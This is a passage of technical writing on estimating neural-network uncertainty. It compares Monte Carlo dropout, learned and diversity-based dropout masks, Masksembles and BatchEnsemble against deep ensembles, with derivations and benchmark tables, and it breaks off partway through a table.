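A Bayesian treatment starts with a prior distribution over the weights and updates it on the data to get a posterior. For a neural network, the posterior is too complicated to compute. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution q, chosen to be as close as possible to the posterior in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Gal and Ghahramani argue that ordinary dropout training already does this for a deep Gaussian process, a layered model that puts probabilities on functions.

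Their q treats the weights leaving each unit as a group. If p is the probability of dropping a unit and m is the unit's vector of learned weights, then

q(w) = (1 − p) N(m, σ²I) + p N(0, σ²I)

The approximate posterior q over each unit's weights is a mixture of two Gaussians, one centred on the learned weights m and the other on zero. Both are so narrow that a draw from q is, in practice, either m or zero, which has the same effect as a dropout mask on the unit. Each unit's weights are drawn independently. During training, the random mask gives a one-sample estimate of how well q fits the data, and the divergence between q and the prior becomes weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights.

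The derivation in Gal and Ghahramani's appendix rests on several assumptions. The prior over the weights is Gaussian, and each layer has many units. The width σ is tiny but not zero, because the divergence would become infinite at zero. The strength of the weight decay, λ, also has to match the noise and the amount of data:

λ = (1 − p)l² / (2Nτ)

where N is the number of training examples and l is a length-scale, chosen in advance, that expresses how quickly the function is likely to vary. People usually choose weight decay for accuracy, and the values of τ and l that this implies may not describe the data well.

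Even when all the assumptions hold, training finds only the best distribution of this restricted form, which may be far from the true posterior.

### One linear unit

The simplest case shows where the spread comes from. Take a unit that adds up its inputs xⱼ, each multiplied by a weight wⱼ, and call cⱼ = wⱼxⱼ the contribution of input j. Dropout removes each contribution with probability p and divides the survivors by 1 − p, which keeps the average output at Σ cⱼ. A contribution is therefore zero with probability p and cⱼ/(1 − p) otherwise, so its variance is cⱼ²p/(1 − p). The masks for different inputs are independent, so the variances add:

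Var(output) = [p/(1 − p)] Σ cⱼ²

With four contributions of 1, the average output is 4. At p = 0.5, the variance is 4 and the standard deviation is 2. At p = 0.1, the variance is 4/9 and the standard deviation is about 0.67. The reported uncertainty is a third as large, although the weights and the input are the same.

The spread also depends on how the unit's output is split among its contributions. A single contribution of 4 gives the same average output as four contributions of 1, but at p = 0.5 its standard deviation is 4 instead of 2.

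Because each contribution is a weight times an input, doubling the input doubles the spread. This is consistent with the growing uncertainty of the ReLU networks far from the carbon dioxide data. But if the training data lie in two clusters on either side of zero, the linear unit's spread is smallest in the gap between them, even though there are no data there. Adding a hidden layer makes the model more flexible but does not always fix this. Foong and three co-authors (2019) proved that, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, there are simple datasets on which no dropout posterior can both fit the data confidently and become more uncertain between well-separated clusters.

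### The fixed-rate objection

The variance formula doesn't include the number of training examples. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer objected to the Bayesian reading on this basis in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They proved that duplicating the whole training set leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, whatever the network's design, because the average loss stays the same. A Bayesian posterior would become narrower, because the duplicates would count as new evidence. When someone averages noisy measurements, for example, taking a hundred times as many reduces the standard error to a tenth.

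Osband and colleagues admit that duplicated data are a contrived case, but the linear unit behaves the same way with new data. Suppose the correct output is always 4, and the unit has four equal contributions that add up to S. At p = 0.5, the expected squared error is

(4 − S)² + S²/4

The first term is the squared error of the average output, and the second is the variance. The sum is smallest at S = 3.2, where each contribution is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 1.6. This solution is the same for one training example or a million, so the standard deviation does not shrink with more data.

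One of Gal and Ghahramani's experiments seems to show the practical effect. They trained an agent to collect rewards in a simple two-dimensional world and chose each action from a single random dropout pass. After a warm-up, the agent reached an average reward of 1 within 25 batches of training, while a standard agent that explores by making occasional random moves took 175. But the dropout agent stopped improving after about 1,000 batches, which they attribute to the random moves it was still making.

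Defenders can reply that the weights adapt during training. The variance is part of the expected loss, so training reduces the spread on inputs like those in the data. Gal and Ghahramani compared drop rates of 0.1 and 0.2 in their tanh networks. With fixed weights, the linear formula gives a standard deviation 1.5 times as large at 0.2 as at 0.1. The higher rate gave more uncertainty early in training, but by the end the uncertainties were almost indistinguishable. This is good evidence that the uncertainty can be less sensitive to the drop rate than the formula implies, but the experiment did not vary the amount of data.

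Another reply is that Osband and colleagues hold the weight penalty λ fixed, whereas in Gal and Ghahramani's formula it falls as N grows. Duplicating the data would then change the trained network, so the proof doesn't strictly apply. But in the linear example, the falling penalty makes the problem worse, because weaker weight decay allows larger contributions and the standard deviation rises towards 1.6 as data accumulate.

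The most direct answer is to change p itself. One can train networks at several drop rates and keep the rate that does best on held-out data, but this is expensive for large models. In Gal, Hron and Kendall's *Concrete Dropout* (2017), the network learns p during training. Gradient descent cannot adjust p through a mask of zeros and ones, because a small change in p has no smooth effect on a given mask. The method therefore replaces each on–off choice with a number between 0 and 1:

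z = sigmoid( [ln p − ln(1 − p) + ln u − ln(1 − u)] / t )

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. When the temperature t is small, z is nearly always close to 1 (dropped) or 0 (kept), and it is close to 1 with probability about p. For a given u, z now changes smoothly with p, so training can find a separate rate for each layer.

The training objective also includes an entropy term that pushes the dropout rate p towards one half, which keeps it from falling to zero. In a full variational objective, this term counts once, while the penalty for noisy predictions is added for every example, so more data should lower the rates. This can't happen when p is fixed. Osband and colleagues accept that learned rates improve the approximation, but note that nothing guarantees how quickly the uncertainty shrinks or how close it ends up to the exact Bayesian answer.

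### Why random masks agree

Even with a well-chosen drop rate p, the ensemble members are closely related because they share many units, which have the same weights in each member. A unit kept by one mask is also kept by another with probability 1 − p, so two masks share about 90 per cent of the units they use at p = 0.1, and half even at p = 0.5.

Training also makes predictions under different masks more similar. Each unit has to work with random selections of the others, so the network does best when no unit is essential and every mask gives about the same answer. The loss does not reward disagreement between masks on unfamiliar inputs. In a wide layer, the effects of dropping individual units also tend to cancel. If 400 equal contributions replace the four in the example above, the standard deviation at p = 0.5 falls from 1.6 to about 0.2, again with no change in the data.

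All the masks also come from a single training run, so the differences between their predictions cannot show what a network trained from another random start would have predicted. Consistent with this, Fort and colleagues found that the predictions of dropout networks stayed close to those of the original solution.

In *Ensemble Model Patching*, Chang, Yao and colleagues (2019) describe dropout and full ensembles as two cases of one scheme. A full ensemble uses one random draw to select a complete set of weights from K trained sets. Dropout uses a separate draw for each unit, either keeping the unit's trained weights or setting them to zero. Dropout therefore has far more possible members, but they are all built from a single trained set of weights.

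### Dropping other parts of the network

With dropout only before the last layer, the backbone processes each input once, and only the small final layer runs K times. Gal and Ghahramani tested this arrangement on MNIST digits, with p = 0.5. They rotated an image of a 1 in twelve steps and ran 100 passes on each resulting image. The network labelled the first five images as 1s, the next two as 5s and the last five as 7s. For the images labelled as 5s, the probabilities varied greatly between passes, which would justify asking a person for the label.

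The drawback of this saving is that every pass starts from the same backbone features. If the backbone gives an unfamiliar input the features of a familiar one, the passes cannot reveal the mistake. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore group last-layer dropout with the shared-backbone methods, which have the same limitation.

DropConnect removes individual connections instead of whole units. For a single linear output, the variance is the same as with dropout. In a layer with several outputs, dropping a unit removes its contribution to all of them at once, so their errors are correlated. DropConnect draws a separate mask for each connection, so the outputs vary independently.

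Both methods set weights to zero. Chang and colleagues report that dropout's zeros often harm networks that use batch normalisation, a common step that rescales the values inside a network using their mean and variance. Their alternative trains several sets of weights for a few selected layers and picks among the sets at random. For an 18-layer image network, this raises the number of parameters from 11.7 million to 13.8 million. They report better accuracy and calibration than Monte Carlo dropout, with nearly the same amount of computation.

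### Choosing diverse masks

Sampling dropout masks at random can also waste passes. In *Dropout Strikes Back*, Tsymbalov, Fedyanin and Panov (2020) found large groups of highly correlated units in a trained regression network. With ordinary random masks, the network's likelihood score needed more than 100 passes to settle. They therefore kept the trained network and changed only how they chose the masks at test time.

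The method first measures the correlations between a layer's units on sample data. It then draws masks from a determinantal point process, which gives each set of kept units a probability proportional to the determinant of its correlation matrix. For two units with correlation ρ, the determinant is 1 − ρ², which is 1 if the units are uncorrelated but only 0.19 if ρ = 0.9, so the process seldom keeps two highly correlated units together. Because units now have different probabilities of being kept, the method divides each unit's output by its own probability, which preserves the layer's average output. A variant called k-DPP also fixes the number of units kept. Drawing a mask is slow for a large layer, but the same masks can be reused for every input.

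Tsymbalov and colleagues tested both versions on six regression datasets, using half of each for training and half for testing. One of the two always had the best likelihood, and the basic version already did well with ten passes. To test both versions on unfamiliar inputs, they split a dataset at the median of a randomly chosen feature and trained on one side only. The table gives the percentage of points on the other side whose uncertainty exceeded that of 80 per cent of the training points.

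| Dataset | Random masks | Determinantal process | k-DPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 55.0 | 70.4 | 71.9 |
| Boston housing | 49.6 | 69.2 | 83.1 |
| Red wine | 50.4 | 73.5 | 60.9 |

The diverse masks did better on average, but the standard deviations are between 23 and 29 percentage points, and Tsymbalov and colleagues advise caution. They also report gains in classification on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using mutual information and dropout before the last layer. On ImageNet, the method needed only 2 per cent more computation than ordinary Monte Carlo dropout.

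Surprisingly, ensembles of five independently trained networks usually had a worse likelihood on the regression data than plain Monte Carlo dropout. Some of this is probably due to the scoring, which treated the spread of the outputs as the total uncertainty, with no separate noise term. A dropout rate of 0.5 produces a large spread that can make up for the missing term, while five accurate networks that agree with one another are penalized heavily because their spread is small. Combining the ensembles with sampled dropout masks consistently improved the likelihood.

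All these masks are chosen after training, so the network has already learned to give similar predictions under them. Masksembles, covered in the next section, fixes a small set of masks before training.

### A comparison with a full ensemble

*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (Chavare, 2026) directly compares dropout with a learned rate to a full ensemble on a regression task. The networks predict how a steel bumper beam deforms when it hits a barrier, and their inputs include the thicknesses of the beam's two steel parts. Chavare trained the networks on 85 conventional simulations and tested them on five.

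Both methods used the same transformer design, with about 6 million parameters and 200 epochs of training. The dropout network had 25 dropout layers with learned rates, which started at 0.10 and ended between about 0.08 and 0.14. The ensemble had ten members without dropout. Chavare followed the displacement of one point on the front of the beam over 101 time steps and counted how often the simulated value fell within two standard deviations of the mean prediction. For a well-calibrated Gaussian prediction, this should happen about 95 per cent of the time.

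| Measure | Monte Carlo dropout | Ten-member ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Mean relative error | 4.50% | 2.89% |
| Time steps inside the band | 100% | 42.2% |
| Mean width of the band | 13.75 mm | 7.65 mm |
| Training runs | 1 | 10 |
| Passes per prediction | 50 | 10 |

The ensemble was more accurate but far too confident. The 2.89 per cent is the average of the members' separate errors, including 6.69 per cent for one badly trained member. The other nine had errors of about 2.5 per cent and agreed closely, but they shared a bias, which a deep ensemble cannot detect. On two test runs the ensemble's bands were only 2.4 and 3.7 mm wide and contained the simulated value at 5 and 6 per cent of the time steps. On the other three, the bad member widened the band to 10 or 11 mm, and coverage rose to about two thirds.

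Chavare concludes that dropout gave the better-calibrated uncertainty with a fraction of the computation, but the evidence for good calibration is thin. The time steps within a run are closely related, so there are effectively only five test cases, all measured at one point on the beam. Full coverage is also weak evidence when the bands are wide. Across the five runs, the correlation between the dropout network's error and the width of its band is only about 0.03, and the narrowest band belongs to a run with an above-average error. A constant band of about 14 mm might therefore have done almost as well. (The widths for the individual runs average 14.15 mm, not the 13.75 mm in the table.)

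Learning the drop rates also leaves at least one setting to choose by hand. Chavare's loss gives the entropy term a fixed weight of 0.001, regardless of the number of training simulations. Duplicating all 85 simulations would therefore leave the best drop rates unchanged, so Osband and colleagues' objection still applies to this version of learned dropout.

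## Masksembles: a fixed set of masks

Monte Carlo dropout draws new masks at every training step, which tends to make predictions under different masks similar. *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues, 2020) proposed drawing a small set of masks once, before training, and using only those. Each mask selects the same smaller network throughout training, and these networks form the ensemble. The designer can choose roughly how many units they share. Later papers usually cite the 2021 version, published at CVPR, a computer vision conference.

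### Making the masks

The method has three settings: the number of masks, K (N in the paper); the number of ones in each mask, M; and a scale, S, which is at least 1 and controls how much the masks overlap.

The procedure starts with K lists of zeros, each M × S long. In each list, it sets M random positions to one. It then deletes any position that is still zero in all K lists, since no member would use that unit. If it deletes D positions, the masked layer has M × S − D units.

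A small example has K = 4, M = 2 and S = 3, so each list starts with six positions. No mask in this example uses position 3 or 5.

| Mask | All six positions | After deleting positions 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 0 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 |
| 2 | 0 1 0 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 1 |
| 3 | 1 0 0 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 1 |
| 4 | 0 0 0 1 0 1 | 0 0 1 1 |

The layer ends up with four units, and each member uses two of them. Masks 1 and 2 have no units in common, while every other pair shares one. In a convolutional network, each mask position stands for a channel, which is the grid of outputs from one filter, so the mask switches entire channels on or off.

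### Width and overlap

The expected width of the layer follows from the chance that a position survives. Each list has M ones in MS positions, so the probability of a one at any given position is 1/S. The lists are independent, so the probability that a position is zero in all K of them is (1 − 1/S)ᴷ. The expected number of units left is therefore

width = MS[1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ]

Durasov and colleagues measure overlap by intersection over union: the number of units that two members share, divided by the number that at least one of them uses. Two masks both have a one at a given position with probability 1/S², so on average they share MS/S² = M/S units. If they share I units, their union contains 2M − I. Replacing I with its average gives

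overlap ≈ (M/S) / (2M − M/S) = 1/(2S − 1)

K and M cancel, so the overlap depends only on S. The formula is approximate because the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages, and it can be quite inaccurate for very short masks. In the example above, the average overlap is 0.28, while the formula gives 0.20. Durasov and colleagues found that the formula closely matched the overlap of the masks they generated over a wide range of S.

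The next table shows the results of these formulas for K = 4 and M = 100. The last two columns concern the weights between two neighbouring masked layers, assuming each layer draws its own masks.

| S | Expected width | Overlap | Share of a member's units that another given member uses | Share of its weights that the other uses | Weights in the full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 10,000 |
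| 2 | 187.5 | 0.33 | 50% | 25% | about 35,200 |
| 3 | about 241 | 0.20 | 33% | 11% | about 58,000 |
| 10 | about 344 | 0.05 | 10% | 1% | about 118,300 |

A member uses a weight only if the units at both ends are on. Any other member has each of those units on with probability 1/S, so it uses the same weight with probability 1/S², or 1/S if only one of the two layers has a mask. Adding members increases the proportion of weights that are shared. With four members and S = 2, each of the other three leaves a given weight unused with probability 0.75, so no other member uses about 42 per cent (0.75³) of a member's weights.

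The last column shows the number of weights between two masked layers, which grows with the square of their width. Four separate networks with 100 units per layer would need 40,000 weights there in total, and the Masksembles matrix has more than that once S exceeds about 2.2. Many of its weights connect units that no member uses together, so software could leave them out, but an ordinary dense matrix includes them. Masksembles with low overlap can therefore take more memory than the deep ensemble it is meant to replace, unless M is smaller.

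### Training and prediction

Training assigns each example to one of the K masks at random. The mask switches off the units its member doesn't use, so the example updates only that member's weights and any unmasked parts of the network. To make a prediction, the network processes the input once with each mask. The K outputs can then be averaged and compared, as in any ensemble.

Repeating a prediction with Masksembles gives exactly the same K outputs, whereas Monte Carlo dropout gives a new random sample each time. But because K is fixed, a user cannot get a less noisy estimate of the disagreement between outputs just by running more passes.

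All the members also share one training run. With four masks, each member gets about a quarter of the examples in each pass through the data. A unit that belongs to several masks learns from the examples of all of them. In the table's example, a unit belongs to 2.1 masks on average at S = 2 but only 1.2 at S = 10. Training four almost separate members in a run of ordinary length is therefore like giving four networks a quarter of the usual training each. Huang and colleagues' snapshot experiments included a similar case, in which independent but undertrained networks did worse than snapshots.

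Keeping exactly M units in every mask also removes a source of noise found in dropout. In the earlier example, a linear unit's four contributions had to add up to 4. Dropout kept a varying number of them, so some spread remained however much data there was. Masksembles with M = 2 always keeps two. If all four contributions are set to 2, every mask gives the correct total, so the members can make identical predictions on the training data.

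The members can still disagree on other inputs. Suppose one mask keeps inputs 1 and 2, another keeps inputs 3 and 4, and every input equals 1 during training. The first member's weights start at (1, 0) and the second's at (0, 1). Gradient descent adds the same amount to both weights in each pair, so they end at (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5), and both members predict 4. If inputs 1 and 3 double and the other two fall to zero, the predictions become 5 and 3. The difference comes from the random starting weights, as it does in a deep ensemble.

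### Between dropout and separate networks

At S = 1, every mask is all ones, so the K members are the same network. Durasov and colleagues describe two ways to move away from this case.

If the number of masks K increases while S stays fixed above 1, training eventually uses each mask at most once. This is effectively Monte Carlo dropout with a drop rate of 1 − 1/S, except that each mask keeps exactly M units, while ordinary dropout keeps a varying number.

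The other is to increase S while keeping K fixed. The overlap approaches zero, the width approaches KM, and the members become separate networks inside one large layer. Each member has its own random starting weights, which were the larger source of diversity in Fort and colleagues' experiments. This is an advantage over checkpoints from one network's training run, which share the same starting weights.

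Durasov and colleagues illustrated the second transition with a small classification problem in which two classes of points followed noisy sine curves between −5 and 5. They trained four-member models, with 100 hidden units per member, at S = 1.1, 2, 3 and 10, and mapped the entropy of the predictions in and around the data. At S = 1.1, the map looked almost like that of a single network. As the overlap fell, predictions away from the data became more diverse, and the map came to resemble that of a full ensemble.

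S sets how much two masks overlap, but no formula gives the correlation r between two members' predictions from S. The effect of a given overlap has to be measured for each network and dataset. At S = 2, for example, two masks share half their units, exactly as two dropout masks do on average at p = 0.5. Unlike dropout, however, Masksembles reuses a few fixed masks, so each member can learn its own solution.

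Even completely disjoint masks do not make the members independent if some layers have no masks, because every member uses the same weights in those layers. When the unmasked layers come first, they act as a shared backbone. This has the same limitation as last-layer dropout, since every member receives the same features from the backbone. Batch normalisation can also link the members, because it may compute its statistics over examples assigned to different masks.

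### A larger network or smaller members

A user who wants less overlap can pay for it in two ways. Let C be the original width of a layer.

With fixed capacity, M stays equal to C, and the layer grows as S rises. Each member is as wide as the original network, but the whole model needs more memory. If the software computes the full layer and then applies the mask, each of the K passes takes more computation than a pass through the original network. For the weights between two masked layers at S = 2, four passes take about 14 times the arithmetic of one original pass, compared with 4 times for a four-member deep ensemble. Extracting each member's weights beforehand would avoid the extra computation, but storing them separately takes as much space as a full ensemble.

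With fixed total size, MS stays equal to C, so each member has only C/S units. This is the convenient option because one can add masks to an existing design without changing any layer widths. It is also the option that keeps storage at about that of a single network. But the members shrink quickly as S grows. If C = 100 and S = 2, each member has 50 units per layer and 2,500 weights between two masked layers, compared with 10,000 in the original. At S = 3, it has about 1,100 weights.

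Raising S at fixed total size changes both the overlap and the size of the members, so either could cause a change in calibration. Small networks are often less overconfident than large ones, so smaller members might have a lower ECE even without more useful disagreement. Holding each member's capacity fixed removes this ambiguity but introduces another, because the total number of weights grows.

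Durasov and colleagues tried both on CIFAR-10 with four masks. When they fixed capacity and raised S from 1 to 4, accuracy, ECE and the detection of unfamiliar images moved gradually from the single network's values towards the ensemble's. When they fixed total size, calibration improved consistently as the masks overlapped less. They write that it matched the ensemble's at S = 5, although the figure's caption lists values only up to 3.

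### The original experiments

The main CIFAR-10 comparison used a Wide-ResNet-16-4, a convolutional network with 16 layers and four times the standard width. Durasov and colleagues placed dropout or masks before every convolutional and fully connected layer. They tuned the dropout rate by grid search, which gave p ≈ 0.1. Every method except the single network used four predictions per input. For Masksembles, they varied S from 1 to 5 and M from 0.3 to 2 times the original width, then chose the configuration with the best combination of accuracy and ECE. The unfamiliar images came from SVHN.

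| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC on SVHN | Relative size | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.91 | 1 | 10 minutes |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 1 | 12 minutes |
| Masksembles | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 2.3 | 16 minutes |
| Deep ensemble | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 4 | 40 minutes |

Masksembles matched the ensemble on all three quality measures with 40 per cent of the training time and a little over half the size. This is the best evidence that the method performs on par with a deep ensemble. But ECE adds little to that evidence, because dropout has the same rounded value of 0.01. On clean CIFAR-10 images, calibration only distinguishes the single network from the other three methods.

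The evidence that Masksembles outperforms dropout is therefore the two-point gain in accuracy and the 0.02 gain in AUROC. Some of these gains may be due to size, because the Masksembles network had 2.3 times as many weights as the dropout network and the table has no dropout network of equal size. Four passes may also be too few for dropout, since Gal and Ghahramani needed ten for a reasonable estimate.

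The methods differed more clearly on corrupted images, which are a form of distribution shift and a harder test than clean images. Durasov and colleagues trained networks only on clean images, then tested them on 19 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity. As the corruption became more severe, the single network deteriorated fastest, while Masksembles stayed close to the ensemble and consistently did better than dropout.

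They also used Fort and colleagues' diversity measure to compare a four-member ensemble with Masksembles at S = 2, 3, 4 and 5, keeping M fixed. The ensemble was the most diverse, but some Masksembles settings came very close. This is direct evidence that members sharing some weights can disagree almost as often as independent ones. But the measurement covers only CIFAR-10 images and the top predicted label, so it does not show whether disagreement rises by the same amount on unfamiliar inputs.

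The ImageNet experiments used a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, and kept its total size fixed. The masks started at the third stage, so all the members shared the earlier layers.

| Method | Mask overlap | Accuracy | ECE | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 50 hours |
| Masksembles | 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 55 hours |
| Masksembles | 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 60 hours |
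| Masksembles | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 70 hours |
| Monte Carlo dropout | – | 0.69 | 0.03 | 80 hours |
| Deep ensemble | – | 0.74 | 0.02 | 200 hours |

Masksembles matched the ensemble on calibration but was two to four percentage points less accurate, and at the lowest overlap it was less accurate than the single network. Inverting the overlap formula gives S ≈ 1.2 for the first setting and S = 3 for the last, so each member's share of the channels in the masked layers fell from about 82 per cent to a third. One would expect smaller members to be less accurate.

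The comparison with dropout is fairer here because both networks were the same size. Masksembles was one to three points more accurate, with an equal or slightly lower ECE. The values are rounded to two decimal places and have no error bars, so the smallest differences mean little.

Durasov and colleagues say that Masksembles trains four times faster than the ensemble, but the figures in the table give a factor between 2.9 and 3.6. They also say that Masksembles performed best at an overlap of 0.5, a setting the table doesn't include. They report that its calibration on corrupted ImageNet images is similar to the ensemble's when S is 2 or more.

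### Tests by other researchers

*Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) proposes a rival method, which the next section covers. It also includes a broader comparison of Masksembles with four-member deep ensembles, on three networks and both CIFAR datasets. The Masksembles networks had almost the same number of parameters as the single networks, so the results apply to the version with fixed total size.

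The table gives averages over five runs for the single network, Masksembles and the deep ensemble, in that order. The unfamiliar images again came from SVHN, and the score was the highest class probability in the averaged prediction.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.0 / 94.0 / 95.1 | 0.035 / 0.009 / 0.008 | 0.897 / 0.895 / 0.913 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 95.1 / 95.3 / 96.0 | 0.031 / 0.019 / 0.008 | 0.919 / 0.922 / 0.947 |
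| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 95.4 / 94.0 / 95.8 | 0.029 / 0.016 / 0.013 | 0.932 / 0.950 / 0.960 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 75.1 / 74.2 / 78.2 | 0.093 / 0.061 / 0.018 | 0.795 / 0.763 / 0.824 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 78.3 / 78.5 / 80.9 | 0.089 / 0.046 / 0.026 | 0.779 / 0.819 / 0.808 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 80.3 / 74.4 / 82.5 | 0.156 / 0.063 / 0.229 | 0.642 / 0.600 / 0.679 |

Masksembles had lower accuracy and higher NLL than the deep ensemble in all six settings. The accuracy gap was 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 to 8.1 on CIFAR-100. Compared with a single network, Masksembles had a lower ECE in every setting, but higher accuracy in only two and higher AUROC in three. Its AUROC was higher than the ensemble's only with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. In the last row, its ECE was lower than the ensemble's largely because the ensemble was unusually poorly calibrated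 there.

The independent test therefore reproduced the improvement in calibration but not the claimed parity. Smaller members probably explain part of the accuracy gap, and the lost capacity would reduce accuracy more when there are more classes. But this cannot explain the whole gap, because the Wide-ResNet, the largest of the three networks, lost the most accuracy on CIFAR-100. Masksembles may have needed different settings there, and researchers have less reason to search for the best settings when they are testing a competing method.

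The paper's ImageNet results test disagreement more directly. Masksembles and the deep ensemble detected unfamiliar images using mutual information, which measures how much their members disagree, while the single network used its highest class probability. With ResNet-50 on Texture, a dataset of surface patterns, the AUROC was 0.797 for Masksembles, 0.809 for the single network and 0.834 for the ensemble. On ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen to fool ImageNet classifiers, the corresponding values were 0.477, 0.508 and 0.525, so even the ensemble did little better than chance. On both datasets, disagreement between the masked members detected unfamiliar images slightly less well than a single network's confidence.

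Accuracy on ImageNet was 73.6 per cent for Masksembles, 77.8 for the single network and 79.2 for the ensemble, a wider gap than in the original experiments. ECE was 0.209 for Masksembles and 0.233 for the ensemble, whereas Durasov and colleagues reported 0.02 to 0.03 for Masksembles and 0.02 for the ensemble. This difference presumably reflects how the networks were trained or how ECE was computed, and it means the calibration figures from the two papers cannot be compared directly.

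With a larger version of ResNet-50, Masksembles reached 79.8 per cent, only 0.4 points below the single network but 2.3 below the ensemble. This fits the idea that larger networks lose less accuracy when their capacity is divided. Several other entries in the same row, including all those for ImageNet-O, are identical to those for a different method, probably because of a copying error, so they can't be used as evidence.

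Masksembles remains easy to try. Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Torch-Uncertainty*, compare six software libraries for uncertainty estimation, and two of them, Lightning-UQ-Box and their own Torch-Uncertainty, include the method. Researchers have also used Masksembles in reward and policy networks, which a later section covers.

Two recent comparisons mention Masksembles without testing it, so they add no evidence on whether it matches a deep ensemble. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) describes it as a middle ground between deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout but does not include it among the ten established methods in its benchmark. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026) lists it among efficient methods proposed to give uncertainty estimates comparable to a deep ensemble's. Its experiments use full ensembles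 of 5 to 20 networks as a baseline and leave out the efficient variants, because the paper aims to improve uncertainty estimates rather than reduce computation.

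## Several members inside one network

Masksembles stores its members in one set of weights but runs a separate pass for each mask. BatchEnsemble, MIMO and Packed-Ensembles compute all the members' predictions together. Members share nearly every weight in BatchEnsemble and none in Packed-Ensembles. In MIMO, training determines which parts of the network each member uses.

### BatchEnsemble

Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, gave each layer one weight matrix W that all the members use. Member k adds two short vectors, rₖ with one number for each input and sₖ with one number for each output. Its own matrix is

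Wₖ = W ∘ rₖsₖᵀ

where ∘ multiplies matching entries. The weight from input a to output b is therefore the shared weight times rₖ[a] times sₖ[b]. A matrix like rₖsₖᵀ, built from just two vectors, has rank one. (LoRA adapters, a subject of the next section, also use low-rank matrices, but they add them to frozen weights, whereas BatchEnsemble multiplies and trains W as well.)

Sharing one weight matrix saves a lot of storage. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. Four members add 2,000 numbers each, for a total of 1,008,000, compared with 4,000,000 for four separate matrices.

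The network never has to build Wₖ. It multiplies the inputs by rₖ, applies the shared matrix, multiplies the results by sₖ and applies the activation function φ:

y = φ((Wᵀ(x ∘ rₖ)) ∘ sₖ)

For a batch of examples, the rows of X hold the inputs, and the rows of R and S hold the vectors of whichever member is to process each example. One formula then covers every member:

Y = φ(((X ∘ R)W) ∘ S)

Suppose W has rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), the input is (1, 1), and every entry of s is 1. A member with r = (1, 1) produces the totals (3, 4). A member with r = (1, −1) produces (1, −2), which a ReLU turns into (1, 0), so changing one sign switches off the second unit. A member with r = (1, 1.2) produces (3.2, 4.6), so both units stay on and the result is close to the first member's.

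Wen and colleagues split each training batch into K parts and gave one part to each member. Each member therefore saw only a fraction of the data in each epoch, so they extended training from 250 epochs to 375. They initialized r and s with random values of +1 and −1, which makes the members' starting weights nearly independent even though all derive from the same W. At test time, the batch contains K copies of every input, one for each member, and the ensemble averages the K predictions.

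### What BatchEnsemble saves

BatchEnsemble processes K copies of the input, which takes K times the arithmetic of one network, so it is faster than K separate networks only if the hardware has spare capacity that larger batches can fill. Wen and colleagues measured a threefold speed-up at test time for four members. But *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction* (Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues, 2020) reports no speed-up, with 2.552 milliseconds per example for BatchEnsemble and 2.536 for four separate networks.

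The saving in training time can also be small. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) repeated every training example four times so that each member saw all the data. BatchEnsemble then took 61 minutes to train, compared with 75 for the deep ensemble and 15 for a single network. BatchEnsemble does reliably reduce storage. Theirs had 11.22 million parameters, compared with 44.71 million for the deep ensemble.

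### The original results

Wen and colleagues tested four-member ensembles on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using a 32-layer ResNet with four times the usual number of filters. The values below are percentages.

| Measure | Single network | Monte Carlo dropout | BatchEnsemble | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 95.31 | 95.72 | 95.94 | 96.30 |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | 78.32 | 78.89 | 80.32 | 81.02 |
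| ECE, CIFAR-10 | 3.27 | 2.89 | 2.37 | 2.32 |
| ECE, CIFAR-100 | 9.28 | 8.99 | 8.89 | 6.82 |

On CIFAR-100, BatchEnsemble achieved about three quarters of the deep ensemble's gain in accuracy but only a sixth of its gain in calibration. On CIFAR-10, it achieved about two thirds of the accuracy gain and nearly all of the calibration gain. The single network trained for fewer epochs, which may have contributed to the difference in accuracy.

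They also measured how often members predicted different labels, divided by the error rate, as Fort and colleagues had done. With all of CIFAR-10 as training data, BatchEnsemble's members disagreed more than dropout's and less than independent networks. With half the data or less, they disagreed about as much as independent networks. By this test, BatchEnsemble's disagreement behaved as epistemic uncertainty should, but dropout's stayed the same with 100, 50 and 20 per cent of the data, as Osband and colleagues' objection to a fixed drop rate would predict.

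### The 2026 challenge

Zamyatin and colleagues found almost no disagreement between members, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which equals the mutual information defined earlier. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 75 epochs with five random seeds, using four members (or four dropout passes) for each method. They tested the networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the most severely corrupted versions of those images, and SVHN.

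| Test set and measure | Single network | Monte Carlo dropout | BatchEnsemble | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 94.1% | 93.6% | 93.8% | 95.2% |
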